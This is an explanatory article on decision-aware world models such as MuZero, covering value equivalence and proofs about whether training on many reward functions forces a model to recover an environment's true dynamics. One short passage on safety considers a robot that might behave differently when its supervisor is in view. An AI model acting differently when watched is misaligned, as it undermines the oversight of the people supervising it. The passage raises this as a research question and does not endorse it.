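# Does training on many tasks give decision-aware world models full knowledge of their environment?

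## Decision-aware world models and the ways of adding tasks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts the results of their actions, and use it to test plans before acting. Such a model approximates the environment's *dynamics*, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action.

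Many world models are trained to predict everything the agent observes. A *decision-aware* world model is trained to support good decisions, and it can leave out whatever doesn't affect them. The best-known example is MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. For a single task, the omissions save effort and do little harm. The effect of training on many tasks is less clear, because each new task may depend on some part of the environment that earlier tasks did not involve. With enough tasks, this could produce a *full model*, one that matches the true dynamics for every state and action up to a stated error. There are serious arguments for and against this outcome, and the answer matters to anyone who hopes that a system built for a few tasks will model little else.

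### States, rewards and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The function $p$ is the dynamics, also called the transition function. A *task* is a reward function, or a goal that determines one.

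As an example, suppose a robot works in a storeroom with 20 floor cells. One cell holds a charger, behind a door that is open or shut. A box slides between five places on a track along the wall, off the floor. A lamp shows red or green, and a supervisor is present or absent. The robot can move in four directions, open or shut the door when next to it, and push the box when next to it. The lamp and the supervisor change at random and affect nothing else. The state has five parts (robot, box, door, lamp, supervisor), so there are 20 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 800 states.

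A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \text{, act by } \pi \,\right]$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward the agent collects $i$ steps from now, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for the step that brings it to the charger, where the episode ends. Under a policy that heads straight there, a state one step away has value 1, a state two steps away has value 0.9, and a state three steps away has value 0.81.

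Agents usually compute values by repeating a one-step calculation, the *Bellman update*. It takes any guess $v$ at the values and improves it by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; S' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,A)}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

The robot starts by guessing a value of zero for every state. After one update, the states next to the charger have value 1. After two, the states one step further out have value 0.9, and so on until the values settle at $v_\pi$. The dynamics appear in this formula only in the average of $v$ over possible next states, so two quite different sets of dynamics that give the same average produce the same update. Decision-aware models make use of this, since they can differ from the true dynamics and still produce the same update.

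### How MuZero works

MuZero's predecessor AlphaZero chose moves by searching ahead with the true rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took the rules away and trained a neural network to stand in for them. The network has three parts:

$$z^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad (\hat r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\hat \pi^k, \hat v^k) = f(z^k)$$

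The encoder $h$ turns the observations so far, such as screen images, into a hidden state $z^0$, an array of numbers. The latent dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state.

To choose an action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search over these predictions, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation follows a branch of the action sequences tried so far, favouring actions that $f$ rates highly or that the search has seldom tried. At the end of the branch, it applies $g$ once more to get a new hidden state and passes that state's estimated value back up the branch. Promising first actions get more visits, and MuZero samples the action it takes according to the visit counts.

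Training replays recorded experience. The program encodes the observations at some moment, unrolls $g$ for $K = 5$ steps along the actions the agent really took, and compares each prediction with a target:

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left( \ell^r(u_{t+k}, \hat r^k) + \ell^v(G_{t+k}, \hat v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat \pi^k) \right) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the observed reward and $\pi_{t+k}$ is the policy that the tree search recommended at that step. The value target $G$ is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the discounted sum of the next several rewards plus the search's value estimate for the steps after that. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

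No term in the sum compares a hidden state with an observation or with the true next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point by saying that the transition function has no explicit target. $g$ is trained only through rewards, values and policies, so a hidden state that omits the storeroom lamp incurs no loss as long as the lamp doesn't affect them.

MuZero planned well despite the omissions. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and in Go it performed as well as a search using the true rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times the search time used in training. In Atari, extra search helped less and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. The Go result is good evidence that a model can support deep planning without any reconstruction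 loss. It is weaker evidence that a model can plan well despite omissions, because almost every stone on a Go board can affect who wins, leaving little detail to omit.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this kind of model a definition. Take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a number to each state. A model with its own rewards and dynamics is *value equivalent* to the environment, with respect to $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$, if

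$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V},$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is the Bellman update computed with the model and $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ the update computed with the real environment. The phrase "with respect to" is essential. No model is value equivalent in general, only for some stated policies and functions, and the set of models that qualify shrinks as those sets grow. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) draws the practical lesson that a model's fidelity is always relative to declared policies, value functions and outcomes.

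Grimm and colleagues (2020) conjectured that these sets are large for MuZero, covering many policies and many functions, because it trains on varied action sequences and predicts a whole distribution of values. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) later proved only that a simplified version of MuZero's loss, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the squared value-equivalence error for the policy the agent currently follows. Driving the loss down therefore drives that error down. The proof assumes that value errors are smooth in a certain sense, and it leaves out the policy term of the loss. For MuZero on one task, the proven guarantee therefore covers one policy, and anything broader is a conjecture or a matter for experiment.

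Dreamer-style agents train on more than this. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which also has an encoder, a latent dynamics predictor and a reward predictor, but adds a decoder that reconstructs the agent's input from the hidden state. Its loss includes the term $-\ln p(x_t \mid z_t)$, where $x_t$ is the observation and $z_t$ the whole hidden state. This term is a *self-supervised loss*, a training signal that doesn't use reward. If the lamp is in the camera image, omitting its colour from the hidden state raises the loss at every step, whatever the task. The decoder is a design choice, though, and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes a variant without one.

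### What one task requires in the storeroom

Give the robot the single task "reach the charger". Write $x$ for the robot's position and the door, and $y$ for the box, the lamp and the supervisor. Consider policies that ignore $y$. Their values depend on $x$ alone, and the average inside the Bellman update simplifies:

$$\sum_{x', y'} p(x', y' \mid x, y, a)\, v(x') = \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x, a)\, v(x')$$

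The updates do not depend on the model's predictions about $y$. A model that predicts the robot and the door correctly gives exactly the right updates, even if it has the lamp never changing, the box drifting about by itself and the supervisor never leaving. In 2021, Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that when values depend on only part of the state, a model can assign any dynamics to the rest without harming plans made with it.

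A model can also drop those variables. Alver and Precup (2023), in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, illustrate this with a squirrel that must reach a nut while a hawk patrols overhead. The squirrel also observes a cloud, the wind and the weather, but its model needs only the squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction. Alver and Precup call a model value equivalent if planning in it yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment, a looser standard than matching every update. The smaller model meets this standard, and planning with it takes much less computation, because the work in one sweep of value updates is proportional to the square of the number of states. Shrinking the storeroom model from 800 states to 40 reduces the work per sweep by a factor of 400.

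| Part of the state | Needed for "reach the charger"? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's position | Yes | The reward depends on it |
| Door | Yes | It decides whether the robot can get through |
| Box | No | It never blocks the floor |
| Lamp | No | It affects neither movement nor reward |
| Supervisor | No | Same as the lamp |

The reward for this task doesn't depend directly on the door, but the model includes the door because it helps predict something the reward does depend on. These links can form chains. If the supervisor always shut the door on leaving, the supervisor's presence would help predict the door's state, and a model that omitted the supervisor's presence would misjudge some routes. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, calls the result of following all these links the *task closure*: the smallest set of predictive coordinates needed to answer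 a family of queries, under the dynamics, up to a given time horizon. A task with a very simple reward can have a large closure if the environment's parts influence one another heavily.

The choice of policies also affects what the model has to include. The value of a policy that stands still whenever the lamp is red depends on the lamp, even though the task does not, so adding that policy to $\Pi$ means the model has to include the lamp again.

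Even the parts of a model that its tasks require may be partly wrong. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, consider a maze with no randomness and one rewarded goal. The best achievable value of a cell then depends only on its distance from the goal. An agent's Q-values, the values of taking a given action and then following the policy, show whether a step leads closer to the goal but not which of several equally distant cells it leads to. A storeroom model could therefore confuse two cells that are both four steps from the charger without planning any worse. *Narrowness* thus covers both dynamics that the model omits and dynamics that it gets wrong because no training task depended on them.

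A model's narrowness becomes a problem when someone wants to reuse it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) presents reuse as a main attraction of world models, because the agent can keep its model when only the goal or the reward changes. That works if the model already contains what the new goal depends on. A storeroom model trained only on the charger can't help the agent move the box.

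### Ways of adding tasks

"Training on many tasks" covers several different procedures. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, keeps them apart with two symbols, $e$ for the environment and $g$ for the task within it. The agent seeks a policy with high average reward over both:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e)$$

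*Reward variety* means that $g$ changes while $e$ stays fixed, so many tasks share one set of dynamics. *Environment variety* means that $e$ changes too, so each task has its own dynamics.

The simplest way to vary the reward is to use a list of reward functions. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) uses Meta-World, a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up an object or pushing it. One Meta-World benchmark trains an agent on 45 tasks and tests it on unseen ones. A *goal-conditioned agent* goes further and receives the goal as an input, so that a single network represents $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ and $Q(s, a, g)$ for a possibly infinite family of goals.

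Zhu usually leaves the task out of the dynamics model, reasoning that the environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Some systems give the model the task's identity as an input, which is called *task conditioning*, and the model's predictions may then differ from task to task. A network trained this way on ten storeroom tasks could learn ten separate, narrow models, so that what it learned from one task wouldn't correct its errors on another.

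Researchers often start adding variety to an environment by changing its layout. In Procgen, a suite of 16 video games, a numerical seed determines each level, and *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual protocol as training on 200 levels and testing on the full range. The maps and artwork change between levels, but, as Anand and colleagues note, walls stay solid and coins stay valuable. Other researchers train one model on environments with little in common. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports two obstacles to this. First, easy tasks that the shared network learns quickly can dominate its updates, and the network can lose its ability to keep learning. Second, conventional designs give every task the same amount of data collection and the same number of model updates, regardless of difficulty. A shared model may therefore lack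 something that one of its own tasks needs, which is a training failure, unlike leaving out details that none of its tasks need.

Open-ended task spaces vary many parts of a task at once. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, which generates three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced a successor with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks and "production rules" that change the dynamics. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with new objects when the two come close together. In some tasks the rules are hidden, and the agent has to discover them over repeated attempts. The study's agent, AdA, has a learned model much like MuZero's. AdA's model predicts rewards, values and policies four steps ahead and has no loss for reconstructing observations.

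| Way of adding tasks | What changes | Storeroom version |
|---|---|---|
| Many rewards | The reward | Reach the charger; push the box to the end of the track; be at the door when the lamp is green |
| Goals as input | The reward, through a goal the agent receives | "Be in cell 7 with the box in place 3", for any cell and any place |
| Varied layouts | Walls, starting positions and appearance | New floor plans with the same kinds of door, box and lamp |
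| Unrelated environments | Nearly everything | The storeroom, a chessboard and a racing game |
| Open-ended task space | Goals, layouts and rules of movement | A generated floor plan where the door opens only under a green lamp |

Under reward variety, every task gives evidence about the same transition probabilities, so a task with one reward can settle what a task with another leaves open. Under environment variety, a task in one floor plan gives no direct information about where the walls are in another. It can help only through rules that the floor plans share. "Full knowledge" could then mean either knowing every layout in detail or knowing the shared rules well enough to work out any layout on sight.

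A formal description can treat new tasks in one environment and new environments alike. The survey of zero-shot generalisation treats the seed as a part of the state that never changes within an episode, which turns any collection of environments into one large environment. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) uses the same device to describe both multi-goal learning, where the reward varies, and transfer from simulation to real robots, where the dynamics or the images vary. This description is convenient, but it does not pool the evidence from different environments, because a task in one floor plan still exercises only that floor plan's transitions.

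A large task count also doesn't always mean that a single model learned all the tasks. DreamerV3's results cover more than 150 tasks and MuZero's cover 57 Atari games, but in both cases the researchers trained a new network for each task with the same algorithm. The results show that each method is general, but they aren't evidence about what a model learns from training on many tasks together.

### Three questions about fullness

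Whether a model trained on many tasks must become full is a mathematical question. Suppose the model meets every training target exactly, on every task. For a given set of tasks and kind of target, a proof can settle whether its dynamics still have some freedom. The details of the target matter. Correct values for a thousand goals may constrain the dynamics more than correct values for one, and requiring correct updates for arbitrary functions is stricter than requiring correct values for policies.

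A proof cannot establish whether a model's knowledge becomes full in practice, because real networks miss their targets by some margin and their data come mostly from the states that their own behaviour visits. They may also pick up facts that no target required. A hidden state can carry the lamp's colour, for example, because nothing in training removed it. MuZero's hidden state has no fixed correspondence with the true state, so researchers have to test what it contains indirectly, for instance by checking whether the model can predict the value of a policy it did not train on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examines empirically how full MuZero's knowledge becomes.

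Whether keeping a world model narrow makes a system safer depends on which parts of the world the model omits and what else the system has learned. A storeroom robot whose model omits the supervisor cannot use that model to time its actions for when the supervisor is away. It might still behave differently when the supervisor is in view, because its policy can respond to things in the camera image that the model never predicts. The omission also means the robot gets no warning when its planned route would lead to a collision with the supervisor.

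## The argument that more reward functions leave only the true model

The simplest argument that training on many tasks gives a model full knowledge of its environment treats training as a system of equations. Each value update the model has to reproduce is an equation in its transition probabilities. A new task can add equations but never removes any. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many of these probabilities, so enough tasks should leave a single solution, which has to be the true dynamics.

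### How the constraints add up

In 2020, Grimm and colleagues studied value-equivalent models, whose Bellman updates match the environment's for every policy in a set $\Pi$ and every function in a set $\mathcal{V}$. They showed that enlarging either set can rule out models but cannot admit new ones, and that the true model is always value-equivalent.

Adding a function to $\mathcal{V}$ puts no new constraint on the model if the function is a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal{V}$. A model that gives the right average of $v_1$ and of $v_2$ over the possible next states also gives the right average of $2v_1 - 5v_2$, or of any other weighted sum. The set of all these weighted sums is the *span* of $\mathcal{V}$. For example, if a storeroom model correctly predicts the chance that the robot will be in cell 3 and the chance that it will be in cell 7, adding a function that equals 1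 in either cell and 0 elsewhere doesn't constrain the model further.

Policies combine in a similar way, except that the weights may differ from state to state. Any policy is a mixture of the constant policies "always take action 1", "always take action 2" and so on. A model that gives the right updates for the constant policies gives the right updates for all policies, so one constant policy per action is enough.

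Every policy is paired with every function, and each pair constrains the model. With $m$ policies that are linearly independent in each state, one more independent function therefore adds $m$ equations per state. If $m$ is smaller than the number of actions, some differences between actions stay untested no matter how many functions $\mathcal{V}$ contains. Grimm and colleagues proved that if the sets of policies and functions are both large enough, only the true model satisfies all the equations.

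### An example with 10 states and 4 actions

An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs. For each pair, the dynamics consist of 10 probabilities that sum to one, so nine are free. The dynamics therefore have 40 × 9 = 360 free dimensions.

Take the four constant policies, and assume the model already has the right rewards. One function $v$ then gives one equation for each state-action pair:

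$$\sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

A constant function removes no dimensions, because its average is the same under any probabilities. Each function that is linearly independent of the constant and of the functions already used removes 40 dimensions, so nine such functions remove all 360.

The paper's own upper bound on the remaining dimension looks looser. For $m$ policies and $k$ functions, it is $|\mathcal{S}|\,(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk)$, which here is $10\,(40 - 4k)$.

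| Independent functions | Dimensions left | The paper's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 400 |
| 1 | 320 | 360 |
| 5 | 160 | 200 |
| 9 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is 40 in every row except the last because the proof of the bound allows the model to be any table of 400 numbers, including tables whose rows don't sum to one. In a genuine model, each of the model's 40 rows must sum to one, which is equivalent to passing a test on the constant function. The bound is correct, but it includes a tenth function that this rule makes unnecessary.

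Even the tighter count can overstate the remaining freedom, because it allows negative probabilities. Suppose an action leads with certainty to the state where $v$ is highest. A model can match the average of $v$ only by predicting the same state with certainty, so a single function determines all nine free probabilities for that action.

### One reward can leave many models

MuZero doesn't train on arbitrary functions. It trains on values, and for a single reward each policy has only one value function. In 2021, Grimm and colleagues defined a weaker standard that fits this case. A model is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

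$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ computed in the model. They showed that this is the same as requiring the right one-step update for each policy on that policy's own value function. Each policy now meets one function instead of all of them, so the multiplication that drove the collapse is gone. Many models can pass even when $\Pi$ contains every possible policy.

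A three-state environment from the 2020 paper shows how. In state 1, the agent has two actions, which lead to states 1, 2 and 3 with different probabilities. Every action in states 2 and 3 leads back to state 1, and each arrival in state 1 earns a reward of 1. States 2 and 3 therefore have the same value under every policy, $1 + \gamma v(1)$, so swapping a model's probabilities of reaching them from state 1 doesn't change any policy's value.

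The effect also appears in Four Rooms, a small grid world of rooms joined by doorways. Grimm and colleagues trained models there to match values, then followed the best policy inside one of them. The simulated agent made many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow, but the errors balanced out and the values were still right. They also trained models to match the result of $k$ successive updates, for several values of $k$. The trained models occupied a region that grew with $k$ and was largest when only the final values had to match.

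The remaining errors don't hurt performance on the original reward, because any model that matches the values of all policies yields an optimal policy for the real environment. Matching the values of deterministic policies alone is enough. Training on one reward therefore doesn't push the agent to correct these errors. Observing more behaviour doesn't always help. Letcher and colleagues proved that for any number of states from four upwards, there are environments whose dynamics can't be identified using any single reward, even from the action values of every policy at every discount factor.

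### What more rewards add

In the three-state environment, adding a second reward function that gives a reward of 1 for any action taken in state 2 makes state 2 more valuable than state 3, so the model can no longer swap the two states. The general argument takes a few lines of algebra.

Fix one policy. Let $P$ be the matrix of its next-state probabilities and $r$ the vector of its expected rewards in each state. The values satisfy $v = r + \gamma P v$, which rearranges to

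$$v = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r.$$

Now take rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, one for each of the $n$ states, and make them the columns of a matrix $R$. Suppose one model, with transition matrix $\tilde P$, gives the right values for all of them:

$$(I - \gamma \tilde P)^{-1} R = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R.$$

If the rewards are linearly independent, $R$ has an inverse and cancels from both sides. The two remaining inverses are equal, so the matrices being inverted are equal, and $\tilde P = P$ for any $\gamma$ above zero. A constant reward of 1 has the value $1/(1-\gamma)$ in every state whatever the dynamics, so the model predicts that value correctly without training on it, and the 10-state environment again needs only nine rewards.

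The matrix $P$ averages over the actions that the policy takes. To find the dynamics of each action separately, the model must also match the action values:

$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_i(s').$$

The nine value functions are independent of one another and of the constant, because the rewards are. They give nine equations for each of the 40 state-action pairs, or 360 again. MuZero's training includes something close to these equations, since MuZero predicts the reward and then the value after one imagined action.

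A real agent usually follows a different policy for each goal. This leaves a small gap in the argument, because each value function then comes from a different matrix, and independent rewards could by coincidence produce dependent values. Letcher and colleagues showed that such coincidences are rare. For rewards that span the state space and any fixed choice of policies, the values fail to determine the dynamics for at most $2n(n-1)$ discount factors, where $n$ is the number of states. With 10 states, that is at most 180 discount factors between 0 and 1. Their result has the advantage of starting from the rewards, which a designer chooses, whereas the 2020 result assumes a suitable set of functions.

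The argument also assumes that the model's rewards are right. Grimm and colleagues describe an environment that cycles through its states and a false model in which every state leads only to itself. With two states, a reward of 1 for leaving the first and 0 for leaving the second, and a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are about 5.26 and 4.74. The false model produces exactly those values if its rewards are about 0.526 and 0.474 per step. If the model's rewards could be set freely for each task, the same false transitions could produce the true values on a thousand tasks, provided the model had to match only one policy's values on each. MuZero's reward loss rules this out, because the agent observes a reward of 1 where the false model predicts 0.526.

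### How many rewards are enough

The storeroom has 800 states, so the general count is 799 independent rewards. We would get them by setting one goal for each complete state, such as "be in cell 7 with the box in place 3, the door open, the lamp green and the supervisor absent".

Environments with little randomness can need far fewer reward functions. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, considers the case with no randomness and a known reward. Subtracting the reward from an action value and dividing by $\gamma$ gives the value of the next state. If every state has a different value, this identifies the next state. If several states share that value, they are all candidates, and a value function from another task gives a second list of candidates. The true next state must be on both lists, so each additional value function can rule out more candidates.

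Small errors don't change the result as long as the states' values are far enough apart. At a discount factor of 0.9, Adamczyk's theorem allows errors of up to about 24% of the smallest gap between two states' values. In a small test with almost exact values, the method predicted the next state correctly for every state and action.

Letcher and colleagues proved that in finite deterministic environments, a single reward function is enough to identify the dynamics for almost every choice of function, meaning one that assigns unrelated numbers to the states. A reward of 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere is an exception because it gives equally distant cells equal values. They also showed that in random environments where each action can lead to at most $N$ next states, $2N - 1$ typical rewards identify the dynamics, or $N - 1$ if the possible next states are known in advance.

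Suppose the storeroom robot's own actions never fail. Only the lamp and the supervisor then change at random, so each action has at most four outcomes, and seven reward functions could replace 799. This works only if the rewards vary with the lamp and the supervisor as well as with the robot's position, which would be true of few useful tasks. The model must also allow only four outcomes per action, because a network that can spread its predictions over all 800 states could match the seven sets of values with other predictions.

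Continuous environments are harder because a state-by-state count doesn't apply. For continuous dynamics with randomness, Letcher and colleagues prove their results only when the goals fill a whole region and the agent follows the same policy for every goal. They leave open whether the results hold when the agent has a separate policy for each goal.

### Counting tasks is not counting constraints

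Training on a single task involves more than one value function. Early in training, the storeroom robot wanders, and its values reflect a slow, indirect route to the charger. Later it heads straight there and the values rise. Each stage tests the model on a new policy and value function, so a model trained for a long time on one task may have been subject to more constraints than a model trained briefly on ten.

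Those constraints last only if training keeps enforcing them, and the proven link between MuZero's loss and value equivalence covers only the current policy. Grimm and colleagues therefore saved past policies with their approximate value functions and added a loss that kept the model accurate for them too. Over 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of experience, this raised the median score, measured relative to human players, by a small but significant amount. The result shows that old policies provide useful constraints that the standard loss no longer enforced, at least in a version of MuZero without a replay buffer. A replay buffer, which stores past experience for reuse, may already provide part of the benefit.

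Grimm and colleagues count MuZero's outputs as additional functions of the state, with one for the probability of each range in its predicted value distribution and one for each component of its predicted policy.

However, there is a limit to how much one task's value functions can constrain the model. In the three-state environment, every value function has the form $(x, y, y)$, whatever the policy. Even the value functions of a thousand policies together add only one dimension beyond the constant. The model can still split probability between states 2 and 3 in any way until a reward function treats the two states differently.

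### What the result assumes

The collapse to the true model needs exact matching, a single shared model, independent rewards and enough capacity.

Exact matching means that the values are right for every task in every state and for every action, including states that the agent seldom visits. Small errors needn't be fatal. For an agent with one policy and a goal for each state, Letcher and colleagues bound the total error in each set of next-state probabilities by

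$$\frac{4\epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon} \quad \text{for } \epsilon < \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the action values for any state and action, added up over all goals. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the probabilities are off by at most about 0.041 in total. But the sum runs over every goal. In the storeroom, with 800 goals, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows an average error of only 0.0000125 per goal, which is far stricter than good play requires. When each goal has its own policy, the bound also grows as the value functions come closer to being dependent.

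The derivation assumes that all tasks share a single model, so the same matrix $\tilde P$ appears in every task's equation. If the model were conditioned on the task, that matrix could differ between tasks, and the equations would no longer combine. The proofs also take the environment's states as given, whereas MuZero constructs its own hidden states. For MuZero, "the true model" could at best mean a model whose hidden states correspond to the environment's states.

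What the rewards depend on limits how many of them can be independent. The storeroom has 20 cells, so a thousand rewards that depend only on the robot's position include at most 20 independent ones.

The capacity premise matters because the theorem has a second possible outcome. Grimm and colleagues note that with enough policies and functions, either the true model remains or no model does. No model remains when the network can't represent the true dynamics, and training can then produce only a compromise. They illustrate this in the three-state environment with a model forced to give states 1 and 3 equal probability after any action in state 1. They fitted it once to predict next states as well as possible and once to give the right updates for a function that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere.

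| Chances of reaching states 1, 2 and 3 from state 1 | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Fitted to predict next states | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Fitted to value updates | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The best choice is A, which is more likely to return the agent to state 1, where it gets the reward. The model fitted to next states picks B. The model fitted to value updates picks A, even though it predicts that A never leads to state 2 and leads half the time to state 3, which A never actually reaches. Models fitted to value updates also led to better policies than models fitted to next states in larger tests on Four Rooms, which has 68 states, and Catch, a 250-state game of moving a paddle under a falling ball. This was especially true under the tightest limits on capacity. Training a network that small on more rewards would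 force it to trade accuracy on one task for accuracy on another, and it would still not contain the true dynamics.

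## The argument that competence at many goals requires knowing the dynamics

Matching the values of many tasks determines the dynamics only if the tasks share a single model and the model fits them very closely. Another argument requires neither condition because it is based on the agent's behaviour rather than its model. If an agent can achieve enough different goals, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The agent must therefore have learned those probabilities in some form, whatever its architecture or training loss.

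### What a regulator has to remember

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that their title is misleading. Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest of the best regulators choose their output as a fixed function of the system's state. Devices that copy their input or always do the same thing also meet that standard.

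In Wentworth's repaired theorem, the regulator sees some data about the system and keeps a summary before it learns which "game" it has to play, meaning which decision it faces and what counts as success. Suppose the storeroom robot looks around once in the morning and then has to work from its notes. The notes can leave out the box if the robot's only possible order is to reach the charger, but they have to cover everything if the order could concern anything in the room.

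The set of games is rich enough if, for any two different beliefs about the system, the best play differs in at least one game. Wentworth proved that, with such a set, a regulator that always plays optimally and stores no more than it needs must store exactly the probability of each possible system state given the data. Without the storage limit, a regulator could keep the raw data and never build a model. The theorem doesn't cover agents that make mistakes, and it doesn't establish which goals would be rich enough to reveal an environment's dynamics.

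### Reading a probability from one choice

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) found such a set of goals and allowed for mistakes by the agent. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Given a goal, it chooses its actions without randomness.

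A goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ at depth $n$ if, for every goal up to that depth,

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\, \max_\pi P(\text{success} \mid \pi).$$

This is a *regret bound*, a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. With $\delta = 0.1$, an agent succeeds at least 72% of the time on a goal where the best policy would succeed 80% of the time.

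Suppose that pushing the storeroom's box sometimes fails, and that we want to know the probability $p$ that a push from a certain position works. (We ignore the lamp and the supervisor to keep the example short.) We give the robot an either-or goal. It can start by moving left, in which case it succeeds if at most 6 of its next 10 pushes from that position work, or it can start by moving right, in which case it succeeds if more than 6 work. It can take as long as it likes between pushes to put the box back and return to its position.

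The robot has no influence over how many pushes work, so its only real decision is the first move. That move is a bet on $p$. If $p$ is 0.7, the number of successful pushes follows a binomial distribution with these probabilities:

| Threshold $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first move | Failure rate after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right | 0.82 |
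| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left | 0.82 |

As we raise the threshold from 0 to 10, a perfect robot switches from right to left exactly once, at the median number of successes. The median of a binomial distribution is within one of its mean, which here is $10p$. A switch at 7 therefore gives an estimate of 0.7 for $p$.

Even an imperfect robot must switch in the same place if its failure rate is below 0.38, because a wrong first move at any threshold would raise its failure rate on that goal to at least 0.38. With a higher failure rate, the switch can be further from the median, which makes the estimate less accurate. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function from the robot's choices alone.

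### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each attempt adds two subgoals (one for getting into position and acting, one for the outcome), and the first move adds one more, so a goal with 25 attempts has depth 51. With $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the denominator is $50 \times 0.9 = 45$. For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.105.

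For a transition with probability 0.01, the error is at most about 0.021. That is smaller in absolute terms but twice the probability itself, so the agent may not know that the transition can happen. If a push works 1% of the time, there is a 78% chance that all 25 attempts fail, so a perfect agent bets on "at most $k$" at every threshold, as it would if the push never worked. On goals with 25 attempts, a perfect agent makes the same first moves for every probability from 0 up to about 2.7%. For the bound to guarantee an estimate within 0.001 of a 1% probability, the agent would need the same failure rate at a depth of about 22,000.

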